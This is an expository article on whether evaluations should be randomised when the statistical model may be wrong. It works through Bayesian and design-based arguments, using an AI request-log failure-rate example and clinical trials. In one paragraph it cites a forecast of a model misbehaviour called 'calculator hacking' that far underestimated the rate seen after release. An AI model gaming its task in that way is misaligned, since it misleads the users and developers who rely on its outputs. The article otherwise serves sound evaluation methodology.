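# Randomisation in the design of evaluations when the statistical model may be wrong

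## What randomising an evaluation means, and what it is for a model to be wrong

An evaluation measures how well a system, treatment or programme works, almost always using only some of the cases that matter. The evaluator has to choose those cases and, if the evaluation compares two conditions, decide which condition each case gets. Randomising means making these choices by chance, now usually with a random number generator, using probabilities set beforehand. Survey statisticians randomise when they draw households from a register, medical researchers when they assign patients to a drug or a placebo, and AI developers when they randomly select which of a system's answers a human will check. Statisticians disagree about whether randomising is necessary in any of these cases, and much of the dispute is about how far the evaluator can trust the statistical model that would otherwise guide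 the choice.

### The running case

Suppose an evaluator has a log of 10,000 user requests to an AI system, with the system's answers, and wants to know what fraction of those answers are failures. Only a human expert can tell whether an answer is a failure, and the budget covers expert review of 200 answers.

Write $y_i = 1$ if the answer to request $i$ is a failure and $y_i = 0$ if it is not. The *estimand*, the quantity that the evaluation sets out to measure, is

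$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

Nothing in $F$ is random. Every $y_i$ already has its value, but the evaluator lacks the resources to observe 9,800 of them. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, study this situation by taking collections of AI outputs that people have already graded in full, hiding the grades, and letting each procedure reveal a limited number. The grades stay fixed across repetitions, and only the draw changes.

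The failure rate over the log and next month's failure rate are different quantities, however the 200 cases are chosen. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI draws user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next answer, and uses the rate of misbehaviour among those answers as a forecast. For one misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and random selection does not reduce errors of that kind.

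The *design* is the rule for deciding which cases the evaluator tests and which condition each case gets. "Grade the 200 most recent requests" is a design, and so is "draw 200 by lot". Each design fixes a *selection probability* for every request, the chance that the evaluator tests it. Under the first rule that probability is 1 for the latest 200 requests and 0 for all the others. Under the second there are about $10^{424}$ possible sets of 200, all equally likely, and any given request belongs to one in fifty of them:

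$$\binom{9999}{199}\bigg/\binom{10000}{200} = \frac{200}{10{,}000} = 0.02.$$

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the same count separately within groups of test items. If 1,000 of the logged requests are long and 9,000 are short, and the evaluator draws 100 from each group, a long request has a selection probability of 0.1 and a short one about 0.011. This is still random sampling, which requires the probabilities to be known but not necessarily equal.

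### Sampling and assignment

*Random sampling* means choosing by chance which cases to test, and *random assignment* means choosing by chance which condition each case gets. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every request) reduces failures. Each request now has two potential outcomes, $y_i(0)$ under the old prompt and $y_i(1)$ under the new one, and the estimand is the average of $y_i(1) - y_i(0)$.

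Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, point out that such an average remains uncertain even after a complete census. An evaluator who grades all 10,000 answers, half of them written under each prompt, knows both groups' failure rates exactly but still doesn't know what the prompt changed, because the system answered each request under only one of the two. They show algebraically that, with random sampling alone, the difference between the two groups' sample averages is right on average for the gap between the groups in the whole population, whatever produced that gap. Random assignment alone makes the difference right on average for the effect of the condition, but only among the cases in the study. An evaluator who wants to estimate the effect over the whole population from this simple comparison needs both.

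If a researcher recruits volunteers online and randomises them between two chatbots, the results can show what the chatbots did to those volunteers. A random sample of users who each chose their own chatbot can show how the two groups of users differ. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) attributes the frequent merging of the two ideas to a habit of assuming, by default, that all observations are independent draws from one distribution. In AI evaluation, the evaluator can sometimes avoid assignment altogether by running both prompts on the same request. This doesn't work when the outcome depends on a person, because someone who has read the first answer can't respond to the second as if they hadn't.

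### Random outputs and reshuffled data

Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same request can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. This randomness is in the outcomes and has nothing to do with the design. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, classify randomness by whether it comes from nature, the experimenter (who draws balls from an urn, say) or the analyst. A language model's output noise fits most naturally under nature, even though a computer generates it, because it would be there whichever requests the evaluator picked. An evaluator who hand-picks 20 requests and generates ten answers to each has 200 grades and plenty of randomness, but no grades on the other 9,980 requests. In the running case, the log holds one answer per request, so this noise has already occurred. If the evaluator cared about the answers the system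 might have given, $y_i$ would become a probability of failure, and the problem of choosing requests would be the same.

Reshuffling is easy to mistake for randomisation. In a permutation test, an analyst takes grades already in hand, shuffles the labels "weekday" and "weekend" among them thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If a lottery assigned the labels, the shuffle repeats that lottery. Otherwise the test relies on the assumption that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that the two groups would look alike but for the difference under test. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, note that statisticians use the names "permutation test" and "randomization test" inconsistently, and this confusion can lead to serious mistakes.

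Zhang and Zhao use an Australian trial to show how misleading a test can be when it shuffles something that was not randomised. Six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services one after another, and the trial randomised only the order of the wards. The outcome was the logarithm of patients' length of stay. Shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in means and a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.72. Shuffling which ward each patient had stayed in gave a p-value of zero to four decimal places and a much narrower interval, from 0.30 to 0.42. But the wards had different specialties, so patients were not exchangeable between them. Adjusting for ward moved the second interval to between 0.04 and 0.19, which does not overlap the unadjusted one. With the same adjustment, shuffling the order of the wards gave an interval from 0.06 to 0.30, well inside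 its unadjusted one.

### Models, priors and risk

An evaluator who does not choose cases at random needs some other reason to think that the 200 graded cases represent the remaining 9,800. A *statistical model* can provide one. It is a family of probability distributions for the outcomes, one for each setting of its parameters. A very simple model of the log assumes that every request fails independently with the same probability $\theta$. A richer one might use the scores of an automatic grader, which can be run on every request. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage design, with machine ratings for all the outputs and human ratings for a subsample.

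The *prior* is the weight the evaluator gives each possible state of the world before grading anything. The *loss* measures how bad an error is, here by the squared distance between the estimate and $F$. Kasy, in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016), then takes the standard next step of holding the state of the world fixed and averaging the loss over everything random. That average is the procedure's *risk* in that state. One procedure may have lower risk than another in some states and higher risk in others, so the evaluator still needs a way to combine the risks across states.

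Take the log with 9,000 short requests and 1,000 long ones, and suppose the evaluator considers two states possible. In both, 90 of the short requests are failures. In state A the long requests add 10 more, so that $F$ is 1%. In state B they add 210, and $F$ is 3%. The evaluator's prior puts 90% on A. One design is a fixed list of 200 short requests, of which, let us say, two are failures in either state. The other is a simple random draw of 200 from the whole log. In both cases the evaluator reports the share of failures among the graded answers. The fixed list always yields 1%, while the random draw has risk

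$$\frac{F(1-F)}{200}\cdot\frac{9{,}800}{9{,}999}.$$

In squared percentage points:

| Design | Risk in state A | Risk in state B | Bayes risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of short requests | 0 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Random draw from the log | 0.49 | 1.43 | 0.58 | 1.43 |

*Bayes risk* is the average of the risks in each state, weighted by the prior. *Worst-case risk* is the highest risk in any state, and is called minimax risk when the evaluator chooses the design that makes it smallest. The fixed list has the better Bayes risk but the worse worst-case risk. The table shows that two evaluators can agree on every fact about the log and still rank the designs differently. It is not a fair comparison of the two schools, since a Bayesian would pick a better list and would not report the raw share.

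"Worst case" can also mean two things. In the table, the least favourable state is the one that is worst on average over the draw. Kasy instead takes the worst state for each list that the lottery might produce and then averages, and under that definition a lottery can never beat the best fixed list. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020) uses the other order, in which an adversary chooses the state knowing the lottery but not the result of the draw, and randomising can then help.

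### What it is for a model to be wrong

Both risk figures depend on the evaluator's list of states, which may not include the true one. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, call a model well specified if some value of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. Otherwise, the model is *misspecified*.

This is different from not knowing the right value. Suppose that the log is in state B, and that the evaluator uses the simple model in which every request has the same failure probability $\theta$. The evaluator suspects that long requests fail more often, and so grades 100 of them and 100 short ones. About 21 of the long requests and one of the short ones fail. The estimate of $\theta$ is therefore 11%, with a standard error under the model of 2.2 percentage points, but the true failure rate over the log is 3%.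 Grading 1,000 requests in each group gives the same estimate and reduces the standard error to 0.7 percentage points, so the larger sample makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

The failure probability is about 1% for short requests and 21% for long ones, so there is no common $\theta$ to find. What the fitting procedure finds instead is the *pseudo-true* value,

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(m \,\|\, p_\theta\right),$$

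where $m$ is the distribution that really generates the observed data, $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution at $\theta$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) insists that this value is the actual target of maximum likelihood when the model is wrong. Bayesian updating heads for the same place. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves, under suitable conditions, that the posterior (the prior after updating on the data) piles up near whatever the prior allows that is closest to the truth in this sense. The narrowing interval is real enough, then, but *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) explains that it expresses uncertainty about $\theta^{*}$ and not about any meaningful physical quantity.

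If the evaluator had given long and short requests separate failure probabilities, more grading would have helped. The two estimates would have settled near 21% and 1%, and weighting them by the groups' shares of the log gives $0.1 \times 21\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 3\%$. More data can also correct a poor prior, as long as the prior gives some weight to the truth, though 200 cases may be too few. If the prior gives the truth zero weight, no amount of data can raise that weight.

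In the common-rate model, $\theta^{*}$ is the share of failures among the kind of cases that the evaluator tests. It is 11% for the half-and-half selection, about 1% for a selection of typical short requests, and 3% for a draw that gives all 10,000 an equal chance. The model is equally false each time, but under the equal-chance draw it still leads to the right answer. Watson (2016), in *Investigations into the robustness of statistical decisions*, reports a similar observation by Hoff and Wakefield that fitting a normal distribution to a population that isn't normal can still recover its mean, though inefficiently. Whether a wrong model does harm depends on the estimand and on how the evaluator selected the cases.

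An evaluator who notices the problem with long requests can add length to the model, but the next omitted factor may be one that the log does not record. Watson's list of common sources of model error includes false assumptions of linearity and independence, patterns that drift over time, and approximations made for lack of time or computing power. Barlas and colleagues add that a Bayesian experimenter relies on the model twice, first to choose the cases and then to interpret them.

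### The question and four answers

If the model may be wrong in ways the evaluator cannot list, should chance decide which cases to test and which condition each gets?

Kasy argues that nobody ever needs to randomise, because under the evaluator's own model some fixed choice always does at least as well as a random one. Many Bayesians accept this but still find randomising useful for particular reasons. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a textbook that takes this position and describes a "naive student" who thinks it makes no difference how the data were collected. In the design-based tradition, inference rests on the known selection probabilities instead of a statistical model. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies this approach to testing AI models.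 Robust decision theorists value randomising as protection against the worst case, since an adversary who must act before the random draw cannot put the failures exactly where the evaluator will not look.

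## The Bayesian argument that no one needs to randomise

A random design picks one of several fixed designs at random, so its expected loss is the average of theirs. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so a random design can't have a lower expected loss than the best fixed design it might pick. This is nearly all of Kasy's argument, and most of the disagreement is over its assumptions.

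### The proof

Suppose a lottery picks the fixed design $d_k$ with probability $p_k$. Each $d_k$ specifies which cases are used (or which condition each case gets) and how the evaluator will compute the estimate from the results. Let $R(d_k, s)$ be the risk of $d_k$ when the state of the world is $s$, and let $\pi(s)$ be the evaluator's prior weight on that state.

Hold the state fixed. The lottery's result carries no information about $s$, and the loss depends only on the estimate and the truth, so

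$$R(\text{lottery}, s) = \sum_k p_k\, R(d_k, s).$$

Next, average over the states. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the Bayes risk $r$ averages in the same way:

$$r(\text{lottery}) = \sum_s \pi(s) \sum_k p_k\, R(d_k, s) = \sum_k p_k\, r(d_k).$$

Finally, let $d^*$ be the fixed design with the lowest Bayes risk of all. Then

$$r(\text{lottery}) \;\ge\; \min_k r(d_k) \;\ge\; r(d^*).$$

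If no other fixed design has a Bayes risk as low as that of $d^*$, any lottery that might pick another design has a strictly higher Bayes risk. In the request log example, the random draw of 200 had a Bayes risk of 0.58. At least one of the $10^{424}$ possible lists must therefore have a Bayes risk of 0.58 or less, and the list of short requests had one of 0.40.

Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, made this argument before Kasy, in terms of utility. If two experiments have expected utilities $u_1 > u_2$, choosing the better one with probability $p$ yields $pu_1 + (1-p)u_2$, which is less than $u_1$ for any $p$ below 1. Kasy (2018), in *Causality and randomization*, compares randomising treatments to adding random noise to an estimate, which nobody does. Noise with mean zero would leave the estimate right on average but increase its squared error. He claims the same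 result for minimax risk, but only when the worst state is picked after the random draw.

The proof does not require the prior to be sensible or the model to be true, because the evaluator uses the same beliefs to choose the design and to score it. A wrong model is therefore not a counterexample, but it does raise the question of why anyone else should care about the score.

The proof also allows several assignments to tie for the lowest Bayes risk. If the evaluator knows nothing about the units, all assignments with the same group sizes have the same Bayes risk, so choosing among them at random does not increase it. If the only recorded difference is whether a request is long or short, the same holds among the long requests and among the short ones. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, claims that for a wide class of clinical trials a Bayesian should accept that randomising is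 harmless. Kasy's stronger conclusion, that randomising does harm, requires a covariate (something recorded about each unit beforehand) with so many different values that no two units look alike. The best assignment is then generally unique, up to swapping the two groups.

### What the proof assumes

*Why Be Random?* asks what would make it rational for an agent to let a chance device partly determine its action. The averaging proof shows that nothing would make this rational as long as five conditions hold.

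The argument applies only when one person makes the decision. Ghosh (2005), in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, quotes the Bayesians Kadane and Seidenfeld, who would not randomise "when only one decision maker is relevant". Ghosh also quotes Leonard Savage, who thought that the blanket conclusion against randomising did not sound right. Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, describes a case in which other people had to be convinced. Doctors in Michigan were using a new method called ECMO to treat newborn babies with a dangerous lung condition. Historically, more than 80% of such babies had died, but the doctors were losing fewer than 20% with ECMO. They expected most babies on the old therapy to die, and would have had no reason to randomise if they had only themselves to convince. They ran a randomised trial because they thought their colleagues would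 give little weight to anything else. Eleven babies, including two treated just after the trial stopped, received ECMO and lived. The one baby who received the old therapy died.

The decision maker also needs a prior that he or she accepts, and enough computing power to score every fixed design against it. Neither is easy to get. Ghosh imagines a presidential candidate who wants to estimate his share of the vote from a sample of about 1,000, and asks whether a Bayesian can do better than a simple random sample. He knows of no simple Bayesian alternative. Scoring every design is also hard, because an experiment with 40 units and two conditions has about a trillion possible assignments. In practice, Kasy recommends drawing assignments at random, scoring each one and keeping the best. With 500 draws, the probability that the best one beats 99% of all assignments is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or just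 over 99%. The evaluator therefore still uses randomness to search for an assignment, but no longer accepts whichever one is drawn.

The chance device must be independent of the state of the world. Otherwise, its output would be evidence about that state, and the evaluator could not simply average over it.

The last condition is that nobody reacts to the design. In the proof, $d_k$ has the same risk whether the evaluator chose it deliberately or drew it by lot. This fails if a doctor can foresee which treatment the next patient will get and steers frail patients away from the new drug. Worrall, who rejects most arguments for randomising, calls this argument for it "cast-iron", although he thinks the benefit comes from blinding, which randomising is only one way to achieve. Kasy similarly suggests in a footnote that an experimenter who fears someone will manipulate the covariates could use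 a final coin flip to decide which group gets the treatment. *Arguments for Randomizing* (1983), from the same symposium as Lindley's paper, makes the related point that a sophisticated bettor on draws from an urn would insist on a thorough physical mixing of the balls first.

### Four units

Kasy illustrates the theorem with an experiment small enough to check by hand. Four units have covariate values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The experimenter treats some of them and estimates the effect by subtracting the untreated group's mean outcome from the treated group's. Under his first model, the outcome of unit $i$ is

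$$Y_i = x_i + d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for a treated unit and 0 otherwise, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance 1. The true effect is 1. With $n_1$ treated and $n_0$ untreated units, whose covariates average $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0)^2 + \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}.$$

We write an assignment as a string of four digits, with 1 for treated and 0 for control. Under 0110 both groups have an average covariate of 1.5, so there is no bias and the error is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Under 0011 the averages are 2.5 and 0.5, so the bias is 2 and the error is $1 + 2^2 = 5$.

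A separate coin flip for each unit can produce any of the sixteen assignments. One time in eight, all the units end up in the same group, leaving no comparison to make, so the expected error is infinite. Kasy then removes the bad assignments in stages. His second model replaces $x_i$ with $-x_i^2$, which reverses the direction of the covariate's influence and makes it nonlinear.

| Lottery over | First model | Second model |
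|---|---|---|
| All 16 assignments | infinite | infinite |
| The 14 with at least one unit in each group | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| The 6 with two units in each group | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| The 4 that treat one of the first two units and one of the last two | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0110 and 1001 only | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each row averages over fewer assignments than the row above, and the assignments dropped at each step are worse on average than those kept. The last two assignments tie, so Kasy is happy to choose between them by tossing a coin. Most experimenters already go part of the way down this table when they insist on equal groups or randomise within pairs, and Kasy asks why they stop before the last row.

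A real experimenter doesn't know which model is true, and so needs a prior over models. Kasy puts one on the whole response function $f(x,d)$, the expected outcome at covariate value $x$ under condition $d$. The function has prior mean zero, and its values at two points have covariance

$$C = 10\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2 + (d-d')^2}{\ell}\right), \qquad \ell = 10.$$

The length scale $\ell$ controls how smooth the experimenter expects the function to be. A large $\ell$ means that units with similar covariates should have similar outcomes. The expected error of an assignment is the noise term, $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, plus the average squared bias over the functions the prior allows. If the prior allows only straight lines, this second term is a weighted squared difference between the groups' covariate means, so the usual advice to balance the means is a special case.

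| Assignments | First model | Second model | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110, 1001 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.77 |
| 1010, 0101 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.05 |
| 0100, 1011 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 2.49 |
| 0010, 1101 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.49 |
| 1100, 0011 | 5.0 | 37.0 | 6.51 |
| 1000, 0111 | 5.3 | 23.1 | 6.77 |
| 1110, 0001 | 5.3 | 55.1 | 6.77 |

### After the data are in

The averaging proof is about choosing a design. Bayesians have a separate argument about what the design contributes once the evaluator has the results. Lindley discusses this argument first because, he says, nobody can sensibly compare two experiments before knowing how to analyse them.

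A Bayesian updates by multiplying the prior by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter $\theta$, and then rescaling so that the total is 1. Any factor that is the same for every $\theta$ disappears in the rescaling. If the evaluator draws 200 requests by lot, the probability of drawing that particular set is about $10^{-424}$ whatever the failure rate, so it disappears. More generally, let $L$ be the list of tested cases, $x$ the recorded covariates and $y_L$ the grades. If the rule $k$ that produced the list depends only on these recorded things, then

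$$p(\theta \mid L, x, y_L) = \frac{k(L \mid x, y_L)\, f(y_L \mid x, \theta)\, \pi(\theta)}{\int k(L \mid x, y_L)\, f(y_L \mid x, \theta')\, \pi(\theta')\, d\theta'} = \frac{f(y_L \mid x, \theta)\, \pi(\theta)}{\int f(y_L \mid x, \theta')\, \pi(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

The rule $k$ comes out of the integral and cancels. A design with this property is *ignorable*, a condition that Ghosh takes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Suppose one evaluator draws 200 requests by lot, another takes the 200 most recent by timestamp, and they happen to get the same list. If they share a model and a prior, they must reach the same conclusion. The design would not be ignorable if someone had picked the requests after reading angry emails from users that were not recorded in the log. The selection rule would then depend on unrecorded information that is probably associated with failure, and the evaluator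 would have to model the rule.

Lindley also derives the irrelevance of the design without assuming Bayesian updating, following earlier work by Birnbaum and Basu. Suppose one evaluator grades exactly 200 answers and finds six failures, while another decides to stop at the sixth failure and reaches it on the 200th answer. If every answer fails independently with probability $\theta$, both likelihoods are proportional to $\theta^6(1-\theta)^{194}$, and the first is $c = 33.3$ times the second. Suppose also that a lottery runs the first experiment with probability $1/(1+c)$ and the second otherwise. Within this combined experiment, the two results have the same probability for every $\theta$, so they differ only in their labels and must carry the same information about $\theta$. Lindley calls this the similarity principle. His conditionality principle is that once the lottery has chosen an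 experiment, it doesn't matter that it might have chosen the other. Together, these principles imply that the two results also carry the same information outside the lottery. This is the *likelihood principle*, that given the model, all the evidence in the data is in the likelihood. Lindley thinks similarity is too obvious to need comment. Conditionality is contested, and he notes that statisticians accept it in some settings and resist it in others, above all when they run significance tests.

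However, the selection rule cancels out of a posterior computed under the assumed model, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, the evaluator graded 100 long requests and 100 short ones and assumed a single failure rate for both. The selection rule used only the recorded length, so it was ignorable and dropped out of the posterior, which then settled near 11% when the true rate was 3%. The selection probabilities were enough to correct the estimate, but they had dropped out with the rule. A Bayesian would rightly blame the model for leaving out length, but that helps only an evaluator who has noticed the omission.

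### Haphazard designs and hidden covariates

Lindley doesn't dismiss the practical worry that leads people to randomise. He gives an example with 80 patients, half of them treated. Among the treated 50% die, and among the others 60%, so the treatment looks good. But the patients differ in some respect that nobody had noticed:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the hidden trait | 12 of 30 die (40%) | 3 of 10 die (30%) |
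| Patients without it | 8 of 10 die (80%) | 21 of 30 die (70%) |
| All | 20 of 40 die (50%) | 24 of 40 die (60%) |

In both rows the treatment raises the death rate by ten percentage points. It looks beneficial overall only because the treated group has three times as many patients with the trait, who tend to survive anyway. A fair lottery would put 30 or more of the 40 patients with the trait in the treated group about seven times in a million.

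Lindley accepts that an experimenter has to guard against this, but denies that randomising itself provides the protection. He observes that careful practitioners look at the assignment the random numbers gave them, and draw again if, say, all the treated men have the same blood type. If they are going to inspect the assignment anyway, they could start from any assignment at all. He calls an assignment *haphazard* if the experimenter judges it free of interference from covariates, and regards random numbers as one convenient way to produce it. A haphazard design lets the Bayesian avoid a full analysis of the possible covariates, which Lindley concedes "would almost certainly not be robust", because small changes in judgement about them could change the result.

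Lindley and Worrall both point out that there are very many covariates. A lottery makes a serious imbalance unlikely in any one of them, but the experimenter draws only once, and the chance of an imbalance somewhere may be high. If a hundred unrelated covariates each had a 5% chance of being badly unbalanced, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. The arithmetic is right, but Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *There Is Cause to Randomize*, shows that a valid comparison doesn't need every covariate to be balanced. The comparison is biased by the combined effect of all the covariates on the outcome, and their imbalances can offset one another. In a large trial, a lottery makes a large combined imbalance unlikely, even if many individual covariates are unbalanced.

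Peter Urbach, a philosopher who wrote against randomisation in 1985, went further than Lindley. He argued that an experiment supports a hypothesis to the extent that it rules out the plausible alternatives, so the experimenter should balance every factor that might plausibly matter. After that, he thought, any method of forming the groups will do, provided there is no evidence that it will unbalance them. Larroulet Philippi quotes him suggesting that experimenters could assign patients by order of arrival or by the side on which they part their hair, or let them choose their own group without telling them which treatment it will get.

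People can be wrong about which assignment rules are unrelated to the outcome. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher from Boston who evaluates a job-training scheme in India and forms the groups by letters in people's surnames, without knowing that surnames there are related to caste. He can't cite a real trial that assigned people in this way, but he finds a close parallel in economics. In 1991 Angrist and Krueger used quarter of birth to estimate how schooling affects wages, on the assumption that it was unrelated to the other factors that determine wages. Many respected economists agreed, and it took about two decades for Buckles and Hungerman to show that season of birth is related to some of those factors. A lottery can produce unbalanced groups by chance, as any rule can, but it doesn't add the risk of a systematic link. So a Bayesian should consider hidden imbalance more probable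 under the surname rule, and should take the same results as weaker evidence that the treatment works.

This seems to refute Urbach's claim that any unsuspected rule is as good as a lottery, but it doesn't refute the averaging proof. A researcher who worries about surnames should give the surname rule a higher Bayes risk, but some other fixed assignment will still do at least as well as the lottery. If the remaining assignments all look alike to the researcher, one copied from an old table of random digits would qualify, and that is close to what Lindley meant by "haphazard".

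Mayo (1987) objected to Urbach on different grounds, arguing that randomising frees the inference from the unknown physical model behind the observations. Urbach (1991), in *A reply to Mayo's criticisms*, rejected this and described his original target as randomisation "as a universal requirement". That is narrower than his 1985 remark that randomising is mostly a waste of effort and resources. Kasy answers the worry about models in more detail.

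### Kasy's answers, and how far they go

One common objection is that without random assignment an experimenter can't tell the treatment's effect from differences between the groups. Kasy replies that this takes a controlled trial, not a randomised one. Suppose the units are independent draws from a population, and the experimenter assigns treatment using only their recorded covariates, with or without a chance device. Then, among units with the same covariate values, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

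$$(Y_i^0, Y_i^1) \perp D_i \mid X_i.$$

The assignment depends only on the units' covariates and the chance device. Because the draws are independent, the other units' covariates and the chance device give no further information about unit $i$'s outcomes once $X_i$ is known, so neither does the assignment.

But the independent draws are a substantial assumption. Kasy's experimenters begin with a random sample from the population, so the argument against random assignment applies only after the cases have been chosen at random. An evaluator can't use this result to justify picking 200 requests by hand. Independence can also fail in ways that nobody records. Suppose that an evaluator tries a new system prompt on every odd-numbered request, while the company's network happens to send odd-numbered requests to a faster server. The evaluator then can't separate the effect of the prompt from the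 effect of the server. Random assignment would break the link between the two, even if nobody knew about it.

Kasy also denies that his approach depends on a parametric model, which would fix the shape of the response function in advance. His prior covers all sufficiently smooth functions, straight or curved, so it includes close approximations to both models in his example. It is much harder to misspecify than the single failure rate in the request log, and with enough data an analyst using it can learn the shape of the response.

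The experimenter has to choose the assignment before there are any data, though, and the choice then depends on how much weight each function gets. Kasy finds "a comforting robustness" in the fact that his lotteries rank the same under both models, but the single assignments don't. Under the second model, 0010 and 1101 have an error of 1.8, against 5.0 for the pair he recommends. Each of the recommended assignments then has a bias of 2 in one direction or the other, twice the standard error of the estimate. A coin flip between them makes the bias zero on average, but whichever one the experimenter uses is still biased by 2.

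A change in the prior can reorder the assignments too. Halving the length scale $\ell$ from 10 to 5 in Kasy's formula gives an expected error of 2.26 for 1010 and 0101, and 3.04 for 0110 and 1001, so the alternating pair is now the best. Treating the middle two units cancels any straight-line trend but leaves the comparison exposed to a response that is higher in the middle than at the ends. Alternating cancels that kind of bend but leaves the comparison exposed to a trend, and a shorter length scale makes bends more likely. The four outcomes can't settle which length scale is right, because the experimenter has to choose the assignment before seeing them. An experimenter who is unsure of $\ell$ can put a prior on that as well, and should switch to alternating once the shorter scale has more than about a quarter of the weight.

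Kasy concedes that an assignment may be optimal for one prior and not for another. He adds that whoever analyses the results need not share the designer's prior, or use any prior at all. That is true if draws are independent, as he assumes, but the analyst still has to work with the assignment that the designer's prior selected. Under each of these priors, as the proof guarantees, some fixed assignment is at least as good as any lottery, but it isn't the same assignment for all of them.

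## Why many Bayesians randomise anyway

Leonard Savage, who helped found the subjective school of Bayesian statistics, thought that randomising mattered. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) opens with a 1961 passage in which he said that anyone who applies the theory naively will soon conclude that randomising has no value for statistics. He added, "This conclusion does not sound right; and it is not right."

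Savage did not dispute the averaging proof. In *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice* (1962), he wrote that ideal subjectivists would choose the layout they expected to be most informative. He thought that if people need to randomise, it is presumably because they fall short of this ideal, and perhaps also because an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

The shortcomings Savage had in mind were vagueness and a temptation to self-deception. An evaluator may be sure that long requests fail more often than short ones, but have no settled view on whether they fail twice or twenty times as often. An evaluator who hopes that a system is safe may pick easy requests and sincerely believe that they are typical. Savage claimed only that randomising, properly used, "may perhaps" help with both. He knew that a random draw can produce a bad layout, such as crop treatments in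 regular slanting lines across a field whose fertility changes from one side to the other. He also admitted that the subject was more baffling for subjectivists than for their opponents.

### How much the answer depends on the model

Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, gave a more exact account of what a lottery does for someone whose beliefs are vague. An experiment reveals each unit's outcome under one condition only, so a Bayesian who wants to know the effect has to predict the outcomes under the other condition. Let $X$ be the recorded covariates, $W$ the assignment, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ the observed outcomes and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ the missing ones. With an outcome model $f$, a prior $\pi$ and an assignment rule $k$, the prediction is

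$$p(Y_{\text{mis}} \mid X, Y_{\text{obs}}, W) = \frac{\int k(W \mid X, Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, \theta)\, f(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}} \mid X, \theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta}{\iint k(W \mid X, Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, \theta)\, f(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}} \mid X, \theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta\, dY_{\text{mis}}}.$$

If $k$ depends only on $X$ and $Y_{\text{obs}}$, the rule is ignorable and cancels, just as the rule for selecting cases did. If $k$ also depends on $Y_{\text{mis}}$, the evaluator has to model the rule and has almost no data to check that model against. A lottery avoids this problem, as does any other rule that uses only recorded information.

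Rubin also argues for the lottery on the grounds that some ignorable rules leave the conclusions very sensitive to the prior. Suppose an evaluator tries the new prompt on 100 long requests and the old prompt on 100 short ones. This rule uses only the recorded length, so it is ignorable. Fifteen long requests and one short request fail. If length makes no difference, the new prompt has raised the failure rate by 14 percentage points. If long requests fail 21% of the time under the old prompt, as in the running case, the new prompt has lowered their failure rate by six points. Both assumptions fit the 200 grades equally well, because the evaluator never ran the old prompt on a long request. The choice between them therefore depends entirely on the prior, and would still do so after 20,000 grades collected under the same rule.

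If the evaluator assigns the prompts at random, each gets about half of the long requests, so the evaluator can compare them directly on those requests. With 50 long requests per prompt, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 percentage points, so a six-point drop could easily be noise and the prior still matters. With 1,000 per prompt, the standard error is 1.7 points, and evaluators who started with quite different priors should come close to agreeing.

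Under a fixed rule that uses only recorded information, two requests with identical records must get the same prompt. Ghosh reports Rubin's observation that if two units with the same recorded covariates got different treatments, somebody must have randomised. An evaluator can alternate the prompts down the log so that some long requests get each prompt, but position in the log is then part of the record, and no odd-numbered request gets the old prompt. The evaluator has to assume that whether a request's position is odd or even makes no difference to the results, which would be false if the network sent odd-numbered requests to a faster server. With a lottery, the evaluator has to assume that the random number generator is unrelated to which requests fail, which is much easier to believe.

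The benefit shrinks as the records get more detailed. If they include hundreds of features, no two requests match on all of them, and even after random assignment the evaluator needs a model to determine which requests are similar enough to compare.

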